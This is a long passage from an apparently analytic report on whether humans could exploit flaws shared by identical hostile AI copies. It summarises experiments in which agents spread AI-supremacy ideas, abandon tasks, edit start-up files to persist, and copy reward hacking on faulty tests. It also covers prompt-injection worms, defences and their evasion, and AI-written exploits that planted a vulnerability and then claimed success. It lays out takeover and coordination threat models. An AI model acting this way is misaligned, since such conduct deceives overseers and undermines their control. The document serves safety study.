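In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project. Five of them could edit files, run programs, send messages and keep private notes. The sixth was told to believe in an idea and spread it, and could only send messages. Each agent had 30 turns. At the end, the software warned the five that it was about to erase their contexts and gave them a last chance to write notes. A language model then scored each agent's notes from 0 to 3. Only a 3, for notes that clearly advocated the idea, counted as an infection. The researchers had also tried judging the full record of an agent's actions and questioning the agent afterwards, but found the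 results too noisy.

They tested two mostly harmless ideas, whale welfare and AI welfare, and two harmful ones, the dominance of one country and AI supremacy over humans.

The other setting, the virus chain, tested whether an idea could keep spreading from one agent to the next. An infected agent met a new one, and each had ten turns to talk. The software then erased their contexts and kept only their files. If the new agent's files contained the idea and would lead it to spread the idea further, it went on to meet another agent. The researchers also used this setting to test instructions to carry out actions, from creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files.

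Papadopoulos and colleagues used an evolutionary process to find messages that spread well. A language model wrote variations on a pool of messages, the researchers measured how far each one spread, and the model then wrote new variations on the most successful. The process usually ran for nine generations in the team setting and up to 14 in the chain. The researchers selected messages that succeeded with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so other models may look more resistant than they would if the messages had been evolved against those models.

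### What spread and what did not

In the team setting, harmless ideas spread among agents running on almost every model tested. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began writing software to translate whale calls. The AI-supremacy idea spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Some Gemini agents that picked up the idea abandoned their tasks and changed start-up files so that it would persist. Seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent commands to the cloud server's settings service.

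More capable models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 resisted AI supremacy in the team, but in the chain it accepted the action instructions about as often as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in both settings. Even when the researchers put the instructions into its standing-instructions file, it refused to follow them and warned the agent it met.

In a variation of the team setting, the infected agent could message only one teammate, who could message the rest. Few of the others adopted the idea, because that teammate rarely passed it on successfully.

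Messages evolved for the chain did better. The action instructions infected 61% of the agents that met the original carrier. Agents that had stored them in their standing instructions then infected 55% of those they met, so two meetings per agent would bring *R* to 1.1. Agents that had stored them in an ordinary file infected only 17%, mainly because they didn't bring the subject up after losing their context.

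Ideologies often changed as agents retold them. After several meetings, a message about American dominance had become one about the type of computer the agents ran on. It still spread, but it no longer served its original purpose. Messages that included instructions to copy them exactly lasted longer. People trying to mislead hostile copies would have the same problem, because an idea's meaning could change by the time it reached thousands of them.

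Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched about 700,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found several attempts to start a mind virus, but no good evidence that one had passed from agent to agent beyond the first step. In most cases a few automated accounts had written nearly all the posts, and activity faded when they stopped.

### A warning as immunity

In the chain, adding one paragraph made agents almost completely immune. The paragraph was a warning that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, with an instruction to refuse any request both to do something and to pass the request on. None of the action instructions spread among agents with this warning.

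The researchers then tried to evolve messages that would overcome the warning. They tested more than 150 over 15 generations on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none got further than one agent. In many cases a warned agent instead persuaded the infected one to remove the idea from its own instructions, using the same channel through which the idea had spread.

Copies that can warn each other are a serious problem for anyone hoping to exploit a shared flaw. Like the instruction to ignore stop signals in KILLBENCH, a warning requires no retraining, and a population that can coordinate can send it to every copy at once. Because the copies have the same weights, a warning that protects one will probably protect most of the others. The warning doesn't have to reach every copy, because an idea dies out once more than 1 − 1/*R* of them are immune, the same rule that applies to a text that stops a worm's copies.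 With the AgentWorm figures, this threshold is 76% of the copies when *R* is 4.2 and 50% when it is 2.0.

Warnings worked much less well against AgentWorm itself. Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of written warning, taken from advice that OpenClaw users published. Across four models, the worm's success rate fell from 65% to 55%, 53% and 37% respectively. With five contacts, even 37% gives an *R* of about 1.9.

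The models were different, which may explain part of the gap. AgentWorm could also arrive in an add-on package, which agents tended to trust, and it succeeded half the time by that route even against the strongest warning. But it still succeeded in 35% of trials when it came as a direct message, so the add-ons don't fully explain the gap. The wording of the warnings may also have mattered. The strongest AgentWorm warning was against changing instruction files in response to requests in outside material. The mind-virus warning described a request to pass the message on, which nearly every self-spreading message has to include. Nobody appears to have tested that warning against AgentWorm.

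A control outside the model stopped AgentWorm completely. It confined the agent's actions to a sealed environment and discarded any changes at the end of the session, so the worm could not survive a restart. None of the 82 OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers could analyse had this control switched on. Hostile copies with good computer skills would probably be more careful about security.

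### Cheating that agents copy

Agents can also pick up a habit without anyone trying to persuade them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a problem they could not solve. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

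Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, they could read their teammates' code and see whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Agents also copied cheats that had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too.

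Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others always submitted honest work, which left 191 free to choose. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated on the first of two problems rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

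Contagion can't explain all of this. In a network with 191 free agents, the 11% who cheated first were about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of them had not seen its code. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when the record was empty. Many copies apparently invented a cheat independently, because they had the same weights, the same problem and the same evidence that honest work would fail. The network results therefore combine correlated failure with copying. The outcome also depended heavily on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents given the second problem cheated.

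Warnings helped here too, if they came early enough. In teams with one cheater and no accept or reject labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 did after two warnings. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Copies that circulated warnings before an attack would therefore be better protected than copies that waited until a bad idea had become accepted practice.

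Clearing an agent's context removed most of the habit. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate for agents that had never seen a cheat.

### Same model or different models

The argument from shared flaws would be stronger if copies of one model influenced one another more than they influenced other models. Vaid did not make this comparison, but the experiments did show that models differ in how easily they follow a bad example. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

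A bad habit can pass between different models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models in a way that led them to cheat, then showed their code to 14 models without that training. After seeing ten examples from a cheating model based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Claude Opus 4.7 used the cheat in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%. GPT-5.5 and the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B each used it in fewer than 1%. The ordinary Qwen model was the cheating model's closest relative, but it may have been unable to carry out the cheat.

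Hu and colleagues also derived a reproduction number for a cheat that continues to spread after the original cheater has left. Suppose each new agent sees *k* earlier solutions that passed the tests, and a small fraction *x* of such solutions are cheats. About *kx* of the new agents will see one. Let θ be the chance that an agent which sees one cheat submits a cheat itself, and *u* the chance that an agent which sees none passes the tests. Cheats then make up about *kx*θ/*u* of the next set of passing solutions, so

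*R* = *k*θ / *u*

With *k* = 5 and θ = 0.1, *R* is about 0.6 for an easy task (*u* = 0.9) and 2.5 for a hard task (*u* = 0.2). Cheats therefore spread most easily on tasks where honest work rarely succeeds. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, one cheat became more common at later steps as the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

Other evidence on whether a shared model matters is mixed. *Contagion Networks* (2026) calculated a coefficient for how strongly one agent's preferences shift another's when both judge the same work. A coefficient below 1 means the influence shrinks at each step along a chain. Agents from one model family had coefficients of 0.14 to 0.30. An earlier experiment with two different models found 0.85 to 1.3, but a mixed group in the new experiments had only 0.12 to 0.19. The same-family figures come from just two runs, which is too few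 to settle the matter.

Agents may also respond to what they believe about their peers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models a wrong answer that seven peers had supposedly all given. Without labels, the models switched to it 13.3% of the time. When the researchers labelled the peers as members of the same model family, the rate was 16.4%, a rise that could have been chance. When they labelled the peers as GPT models, it was 6.9%. These differences mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The researchers wrote the peers' answers themselves, so the experiment tested the effect of the labels, not of shared weights.

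There is little evidence that copies find one another especially persuasive. Uniformity matters more because all the copies are about equally susceptible to an idea. Suppose an idea spreads in 55% of meetings and each agent meets three others, so each agent passes it to an average of 1.65 others (*R* = 1.65). If half of the agents ran on an immune model, *R* would fall to about 0.8 and the idea would die out, much as rice blast spread poorly in Yunnan's fields of mixed rice varieties. A uniform population has no such barrier if its model is susceptible, but the idea cannot spread at all if its model is immune.

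### Reaching a coalition through one copy

These experiments show that people can sometimes affect many agents by reaching only one. But an agent has to keep working to pass a text on, so a text that misleads or distracts agents is more likely to spread than one that makes them stop at once.

The idea could work without being harmful in the ordinary sense. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents rejected AI supremacy and then put their effort into whales, and a hostile population that diverted its effort in this way would be less dangerous for a while. But agents with a task picked up the action instructions less often than idle ones, usually because the infected agent was too busy to mention them. Hostile copies would have work to do and an enemy to watch for, and they would presumably be most suspicious of ideas that conflicted with their goals.

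None of the studies tested a coalition that expects an attack and authenticates its messages. Members of such a coalition could cryptographically sign every message they send and ignore anything unsigned. People could then no longer pose as one of the copies, and would have to reach a genuine copy through outside material it had to read, such as a web page or file.

A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the sender is right. A copy that had accepted a false idea would sign its messages like any other copy. OpenClaw has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 backup configurations and found that 29 controlled who could log in to the agent, but these controls do not protect against AgentWorm, which acts inside sessions that are already open.

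To contain a genuine but misled member, the coalition would have to check the content of messages as well as their senders. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* breaks the reproduction number into factors that defenders can reduce separately. Isolating agents reduces their contacts, quarantining suspicious material keeps it from reaching them, and cancelling an infected agent's credentials shortens the time it has to infect others. A well-prepared coalition might automate all of this, and nobody has measured how far an idea introduced through one copy would spread against such defenses.

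## The race between finding a flaw and repairing it

Isolating a misled copy limits the damage, but the other copies still have the weakness that people used to mislead it. The fifth premise of the argument from shared flaws is that people can exploit this weakness on a larger scale before the copies repair it.

### Six stages

After humans find a flaw and start using it, the AIs have to notice that it is being used, devise a repair, test it and install it on every copy. If there are millions of copies and they think faster than humans do, they would complete some of these stages much sooner than a human organisation could, but not all of them.

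Writing a repair may take only a small part of the time that attackers have to exploit a flaw. In 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in cPanel, software that web hosts use to manage their servers. The chief executive of a hosting company, cited by the security blog Patch Day Alert, said the attacks had begun by late February. Someone reported the flaw to cPanel's makers about two weeks before the public warning, and the makers reportedly replied at first that nothing was wrong. By cPanel's account, they released a repair on 28 April, about 28 hours after confirming the flaw. The attackers had about two months, and programmers working a hundred times faster would have shortened that by about a day.

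AI copies would gain most in searching for flaws, writing repairs and installing them, since they can try many inputs at once and have no customers who put off updates. Having many copies can also help them notice an attack. If an input makes a copy fail in one encounter in 100,000, and a million copies each encounter it once, about ten will fail, and the copies can compare the ten records. They are less likely to notice an input that misleads copies without obvious signs, since the other copies may not recognise the result as a failure.

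Testing a repair is harder to speed up. CrowdStrike sent its faulty update to all its customers without catching the fault. Copies that installed every repair everywhere within minutes would risk the same kind of failure, and people who slipped a false repair into the distribution channel could cause one on purpose. Trying each repair on a few copies first would be safer, but some faults take days to appear, however fast the copies think.

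### Filters and new weights

The quickest repair is a filter that blocks the harmful input, or a warning in each copy's instructions. Copies could share either within minutes. Software companies already work at a similar speed. On 17 July 2026 the makers of WordPress, a program that runs many of the world's websites, patched a flaw that let anyone take over a site without a password. *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), by the WordPress security company Wordfence, reports that the makers forced an automatic update on affected sites. Wordfence gave its paying customers a filter the same day, but users of its free version had to wait 30 days.

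UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that the first attacks came about an hour and a half after the patch. A patch reveals the flaw it fixes, so anyone who has not yet installed it is in more danger than before. People could likewise learn of a flaw from the AI copies' repairs, but they could exploit it only in copies that had not yet installed them.

A filter for a language model can also be quick to make. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues had a language model write variations on one example of each of several jailbreak methods, then trained a filter on the results. The filter cut the success rate of those methods more than 240-fold, and that of attacks that differed from the examples more than 15-fold.

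Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection do much worse against an attacker who studies them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. With attacks adapted to each defence, the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A commercial service that combines several safeguards may hold up better. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, describes it as unclear whether anyone will ever solve prompt injection.

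Few figures exist on how long developers take to fix a newly reported weakness in a language model. The Claude refusal string is a poor guide to repair times because it is a test feature.

Changing the weights could remove a flaw that a filter only covers up, but it requires training and then much more testing. It can also reduce a model's other abilities, as when nine rounds of training against adversaries weakened KataGo's ordinary play. Copies with goals of their own would have another reason to hesitate, because fine-tuning can change a model in unintended ways and a repaired copy might no longer share their goals. They would have to judge the new model's goals from its behaviour, which human developers still find difficult. They might prefer to keep a flaw they knew about and rely on filters.

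### A model of discovery

Suppose that neither side has yet found a particular flaw. On any day humans have a small chance *h* of finding it, and the copies have a small chance *a* of finding and fixing it. The probability that humans get there first is their share of the combined rate:

*h* / (*h* + *a*)

If the copies find flaws 19 times faster than humans, humans have a 1/20, or 5%, chance of finding a given flaw first. But a complicated model probably has many flaws. If it has 50 and the searches for them are independent, the copies have a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of finding every one of them first. Humans therefore have about a 92% chance of being first to at least one.

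That figure overstates what humans would have when they needed it, because the copies may find the same flaw later. Humans hold a flaw after *t* days only if they have found it by then and the copies have not. The probability of this is

(1 − e⁻ʰᵗ) × e⁻ᵃᵗ

where e is about 2.718. Suppose that the copies take an average of 30 days to find and fix a flaw, and that humans take an average of 570 days to find one. With 50 flaws, the results are as follows.

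| Days since both sides began searching | Chance that humans hold a given flaw | Chance that they hold at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 47% |
| 30 | 1.9% | 61% |
| 90 | 0.7% | 31% |
| 180 | 0.07% | 3% |

The chance peaks at about 61% after a month and falls close to zero within six months. A flaw that humans hold has only a 37% chance of lasting another 30 days, so under Axelrod and Iliev's rule they should usually use it soon.

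The assumption that flaws are independent favours humans, because flaws often share a cause and copies that find one may repair the whole group. If the 50 flaws belonged to five such groups, humans' chance of being first to at least one would drop from 92% to 23%.

If an obscure flaw slows both sides equally, humans still have a 5% chance of finding it first. A flaw that is especially hard for the copies to find is much more valuable. If they could never find one of the 50, people would eventually find it and could keep it in reserve as long as they liked. For example, self-play never exposed KataGo's mistake about rings. However, the copies could search without relying on their own judgement. The program that first exploited the rings learned by trial and error, and hostile copies could train similar programs to attack themselves.

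The stock of flaws is also unlikely to stay fixed, since new software, new training and even repairs can add to it. If *b* new flaws appear each day, the average number that humans hold will settle at

*bh* / (*a*(*h* + *a*))

At the rates in the example, humans would have at least one flaw to exploit about 14% of the time if a new one appeared every ten days, and 78% of the time if a new one appeared every day. Copies that kept modifying themselves to gain new abilities would therefore give people more chances than copies that stopped changing and concentrated on repairs.

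### How long secret flaws used to last

The speeds in the example are invented, and nobody has measured real ones for a contest between people and AI copies. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined just over 200 secret vulnerabilities that a private group had developed ways to exploit between 2002 and 2016. On average, they lasted 6.9 years before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. After a year, outsiders had typically found about 5.7% of a given stockpile.

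Someone who knew of a secret flaw in those years could usually wait to use it without losing the chance. But the figures come from a single group, and from a time when finding flaws took skilled people weeks or months.

AI has since made the search for flaws much faster. In August 2025, seven teams in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, used AI systems to find 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. DARPA had planted those flaws in real software and reported that the systems also repaired 43 of them. AI can also help exploit known flaws. In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025), models produced working demonstrations in up to 68–72% of cases when given public reports of the vulnerabilities and further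 help.

AI may speed up repairs less than it speeds up the search for flaws. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* expresses less confidence in AI's ability to patch flaws than in its ability to find them, because a patch often requires a broader understanding of the program and more testing. Human review can also slow repairs. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) explains that a team member must read each report and try to reproduce the problem before it gets a verdict. Hostile copies would not face this limit, since they could assign thousands of copies to check reports.

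### PHP2Shell

Daubois's team was then about to release its most important repair, which fixed two related flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over such a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how long the repair took and why.

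In 2024 a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws while fixing something else. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team drafted several repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so work stopped and restarted over many months. The foundation has since called the delay "a structural failure".

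On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying cause the same day. In RAND's data, two parties seldom found the same flaw within a year.

The two discoveries may not have been as independent as they seem. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI presumably used a model of its own. A scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the foundation had arranged earlier in the year, apparently did not reveal how serious the problem was. One episode proves little, but it suggests that people who use the same model to search for flaws in hostile copies might mostly find flaws that the copies were also about to find. A different model might find fewer flaws overall but more that the copies had missed.

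The repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. It was released publicly 71 days after Calif's report, partly because the developers first had to get it to the largest web hosts in secret. Faster thinking would not have shortened the whole process. If a tenth of the time was spent waiting for other people, developers who worked a hundred times faster would still have needed nearly eight days.

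The flaws became known shortly before the official patches were released. Poireault (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that Amazon detected an attempt to exploit them on 17 October. Whittaker (2026) suggests in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. On 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and the next morning another company released software that already contained the repair. The official patches followed that day, 21 October.

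Many people expected a disaster. Website owners took their sites offline, and some shared settings changes that might block an attack until they could install the patch. In *PHP2Shell*, Tsai (2026) quotes a PHP developer who warned that only the patch would work.

The mass break-ins did not happen. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, counted millions of attempts. But Constantin (2026) reported the next day in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded.

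Nearly every server had the flaws, but no single attack worked on all of them. *I want my Wednesday back* (Luitjes, 2026) explains that an attack had to match the exact version of the software and how the server divided up its work. An attacker who didn't know these details might need 50,000 attempts on one site, which would take days and probably alert the owner.

*Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com* (Pavur, 2026) describes a public test that supports this explanation. Pavur put the key to $500 of bitcoin on a vulnerable server and invited strangers to take it. Tens of thousands tried over about 26 hours, but only one person got the key, using an attack written for that server's particular settings.

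Some skilled attackers did succeed elsewhere. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls (devices that screen network traffic) in four countries. Manufacturers often ship such devices with identical software, so an attack that works on one may work on many others. AI copies with the same weights may be more like these firewalls than like the varied web servers, unless their contexts differ enough to interfere with an attack.

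The October patches covered only PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, although every version since 5.4 had the flaws (*Reputation Radar #17*, 2026). Many servers still ran outdated versions (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). A related flaw became public two days after the release, and its repair was due on 19 November, almost four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The patches released that day also corrected an incomplete repair from October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that made the original kind of attack possible again.

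### One mistake in many exploits

The attackers may have had a shared weakness too. About ten hours after the PHP2Shell flaws became public, Elias Taylor's blog post *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* (2026) reported that many AI-written exploits contained the same mistake. Thousands of supposed exploits had already appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but none of them worked on an ordinary PHP server. Most needed the server to have another serious vulnerability already, and in some cases the AI had added that vulnerability to the test server and then announced success.

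Taylor thought it unlikely that so many people had independently made such a strange choice. They had probably all left the decision to Claude or a similar model, which made the same choice for each of them.

The claim is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Taylor linked to three examples, but did not count how many exploits had the mistake or establish which models had written them. Some authors may have copied others. The following week, Sanabria, a security specialist, wrote that none of the public exploits seemed to work, but did not report that they failed for the same reason. Anyone could test the claim by drawing a random sample of the exploits and checking who or what wrote each one.

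If Taylor is right, thousands of attempts achieved little more than a few would have. Hostile copies searching for their own weaknesses could have the same problem, because a million of them might all pursue the same mistaken idea. In the discovery model, *a* would then be high for some flaws and close to zero for others, which would help humans. People who relied on one model for their own search would be just as likely to waste their effort.

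### Repair times compared

The cases in the table are not strictly comparable, because in some of them nobody knows when the first attack took place.

| Case | Time from first known use or failure to repair | What took longest |
|---|---|---|
| Maize with Texas cytoplasm, 1970 | More than one season | Growing enough normal seed |
| Naval Enigma | Not repaired by the end of the war | Noticing the break |
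| Morris worm, 1988 | Six days for most machines | Getting repairs to disconnected sites |
| KataGo and ring-shaped groups | Not repaired after about 17 months of training | Covering every kind of ring |
| Traffic cones on robotaxis, 2023 | No repair announced | Finding a repair that would be safe |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Days for many machines | Deleting a file on each computer by hand |
| Waymo cars and school buses, 2025 | Eight weeks, but some violations continued | Finding the cause |
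| Claude refusal string, 2026 | About four months | Probably deciding to act |
| cPanel, 2026 | About two months | Noticing the attacks and accepting the report |
| WordPress, 2026 | The patch came 90 minutes before the first known attack | Installing the patch |
| PHP2Shell, 2026 | Four days, or ten weeks from the first full report | Agreeing on a repair and writing it |

Most of the delays came from people who had not noticed the problem, could not agree on what to do about it, or had to visit machines one at a time. Writing the repair was seldom the slowest step. Hostile copies could avoid many of these human delays. If the flaw were in their software, they could probably repair it within hours of noticing it.

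KataGo's developer faced none of these delays, but the flaw was in the program's weights, and retraining missed some kinds of ring. A weakness that a language model has learned may be similarly hard to remove, even for copies that work very fast. The filters that *The Attacker Moves Second* tested also failed mostly because new attacks differed from the ones the filters' designers had in mind. People who find one such weakness may therefore be able to find a variation on it after each repair.

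These cases are probably not typical. They are well known partly because the repairs were slow or the damage was large, while flaws fixed quietly within an hour leave little record.

### Who can study the model at leisure

In the discovery model, *h* and *a* are fixed, but in practice both depend on who has the AI's weights and enough computing power to study them. Both sides would probably have the weights.

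People could study their copy on a computer with no network connection, so the copy could not warn the others and no hostile copy would see the failed attempts. This is a considerable advantage over testing inputs on the hostile copies, where each attempt might reveal what people were looking for.

But the copy people held would gradually go out of date. They might not know what instructions, filters or further training the hostile copies had added since the split. Fine-tuning alone stopped some of the jailbreaks that Tan and colleagues had prepared on base models. The hostile copies, however, could test themselves in their current form.

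Computing power matters as much as access. If attacks on language models take as much computing to find as attacks on KataGo did, the copies would have to divert chips from other work to search for their own flaws. They would also have to find every serious flaw, because people might need only one. But if the copies controlled most of the world's chips, they might have enough for the search anyway.

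People could improve their chances by finding weaknesses before a conflict begins. Developers already look for weaknesses before they release a model, and they could keep some secret instead of training them all away. Suppose they held ten when the conflict began, and the copies needed an average of 30 days to find and fix each one. The chance that at least one still worked would be 99% after 30 days, 40% after 90 days and about 2% after 180 days.

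Keeping such a stock would carry risks. Criminals might discover the same weaknesses while the model was in ordinary use, and the developer would have left its customers exposed. The developer would also have to keep its records of the weaknesses out of the AI's reach, which is difficult at a company where AI agents do much of the work. If it used copies of the same model to search for weaknesses, any that were already hostile could learn about them or hide the ones they found.

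## Shared flaws weighed against coordination

Keeping a secret stock of known AI weaknesses is worth the risks only if exploiting one could change the outcome of a conflict. That depends on what share of the hostile copies an attack would stop, and on whether the copies gain more from being identical than they lose.

### Reach and effect in the earlier cases

The earlier cases differ widely in their reach and in how severely they affected the members they reached.

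| Case | What the members shared | Who found the weakness | How it reached them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, 1970 | Texas cytoplasm | Nobody (a fungus mutated) | Spores on the wind | About 15% of the harvest lost, partly to drought |
| Naval Enigma | The machine's design and daily keys | Polish and British codebreakers | No delivery needed | The Allies read many of the messages |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Versions of Unix | A graduate student | From machine to machine | At most 5–10% of the internet infected |
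| KataGo | Model weights | A program that researchers trained | As moves in a game | 97% of games lost before the repairs |
| Traffic cones, 2023 | A habit of stopping when in doubt | Protesters | By hand, one car at a time | Each car stuck until someone removed the cone |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Security software | Nobody (an accident) | The company's update channel | Under 1% of Windows machines crashed |
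| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | A remote help desk | Nobody (a substation fire) | Hundreds of dark traffic lights | 1,593 stops, nearly all temporary |
| Claude refusal string, 2026 | A test feature of Anthropic's service | Anthropic, which published it | Web pages and messages | At least one agent silenced for hours |
| KILLBENCH | Model weights | Researchers | The test software inserted it | 0–98% of agents stopped, depending on the model, text and instructions |
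| PHP2Shell, 2026 | A programming language | Researchers using AI | Requests over the internet | 24 firewalls compromised, but no mass break-ins |

KataGo and some of the KILLBENCH agents failed almost every time they received the harmful input. These two cases involve model weights most directly, which is encouraging for the argument from shared flaws. But in both cases the input was certain to reach its target, whereas the maize fungus and the Morris worm had to spread on their own, and most of the population escaped harm.

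CrowdStrike's update came closest to both reaching many machines and reliably affecting them, because it arrived through a channel the machines trusted. If people controlled such a channel to hostile AI copies, they would hardly need a shared flaw, since they could order the copies to shut down.

People have separately found a weakness in a model's weights, delivered an input to most of a large population outside a test, and stopped most of the members that received an input. None of these cases combined all three steps, and nobody seems to have attempted the combination.

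### What copies gain from being alike

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described the advantages of sameness for emulations, hypothetical software models of human brains. He expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

A group of identical AI copies has to learn each skill only once. It could teach millions of copies by different methods, delete all but the one that learned best, and fill every post with copies of that one. It could also save a worker's state when it is most alert and start a new copy from that state for each short task.

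The group could establish trust in a similar way, by testing one saved version in staged situations and inspecting its software. The results would apply to every new copy made from it. Experience might later change a copy's values, so members would accept being deleted after a limited time and replaced with fresh copies. Shulman thought billions of copies made this way could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with identical loyalties.

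Copies can also predict one another. If people cut the network between two data centres, a copy in one can guess what the copies in the other will do by considering what it would do in their place. But people who have the weights can make the same prediction by running their own copy in the same situation. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes emulations with a related fear, that a stolen copy would expose their secrets.

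Shulman's system of replacing copies bears on shared flaws, though he did not discuss them. Restarting from a saved state would clear any false idea a copy had picked up, just as a fresh context removed most of the cheating habit in Vaid's experiments. It would also give every new copy the same flaw, unchanged, so an input that people had tested against the saved state would keep working until the group changed that state.

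Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values might improve coordination only slightly. People who want different things already coordinate through property rights, contracts and trade, and groups with identical values can still coordinate poorly. Keeping values uniform can also be hard, because the parts of a large system may diverge as they adapt to different circumstances. A group that copies only one version also loses innovation. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may be hard to merge, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. However, Hanson accepted that copies of one intensively trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate.

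Some of these drawbacks would probably be smaller for a hostile population of language models. Their weights usually stay fixed while they work, so their values may drift less than an emulation's would, although a long context can still change how a copy behaves. They also could not rely on human courts to enforce their contracts, so shared goals would be more useful to them than to Hanson's traders.

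Copies with identical weights may not share goals. If each copy's main goal is to keep itself running, two copies will compete for the last available machine.

### Coordination between different AI systems

Few people seem to have asked directly whether humans could defeat identical AI copies by exploiting a flaw they all share. Writers who doubt that AI systems could unite against humanity have mostly considered systems that differ from one another. In the 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (80,000 Hours), Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from AIs at different companies having to coordinate. He still thought that humans would be in serious trouble if almost all the AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. Copies of one model would avoid much of the difficulty of coordinating.

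The closest exchange concerns Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report on whether AI systems that seek power against their developers' intentions could permanently disempower humanity. Commenting on a draft in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that, unless one system suddenly leapt ahead, a takeover would require many AIs to go wrong in a correlated way and to deceive people together from the start. He found this implausible. American and Chinese military AIs, for example, would have been built to fight each other, and he doubted that people would put the same or very similar systems in charge of every army.

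Carlsmith replied that Aschenbrenner was treating wrong goals, deception and coordination as one thing. AI systems could all have the wrong goals because nobody had worked out how to give them the right ones, and many might then deceive people without planning it together. Carlsmith also did not assume that AIs would collaborate, because humans could lose power to AIs that were competing with one another. Chimpanzees have lost power to humans even though humans often fight among themselves.

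For Aschenbrenner, correlated failure means that the AIs turn against people together, so differences between them protect humanity. The argument from shared flaws relies on their similarity instead. People can play hostile AIs off against each other only if the AIs differ, but then one flaw is unlikely to stop them all. A hostile population would have shared flaws, internal rivalries, or both to some degree, but it might be able to keep both weaknesses small.

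### When 28% of the copies survive

Suppose people deliver a harmful input to 90% of a million hostile copies, and it stops 80% of those it reaches. The input stops 720,000 copies. Of the 280,000 that remain, 100,000 never received it and 180,000 received it but kept running.

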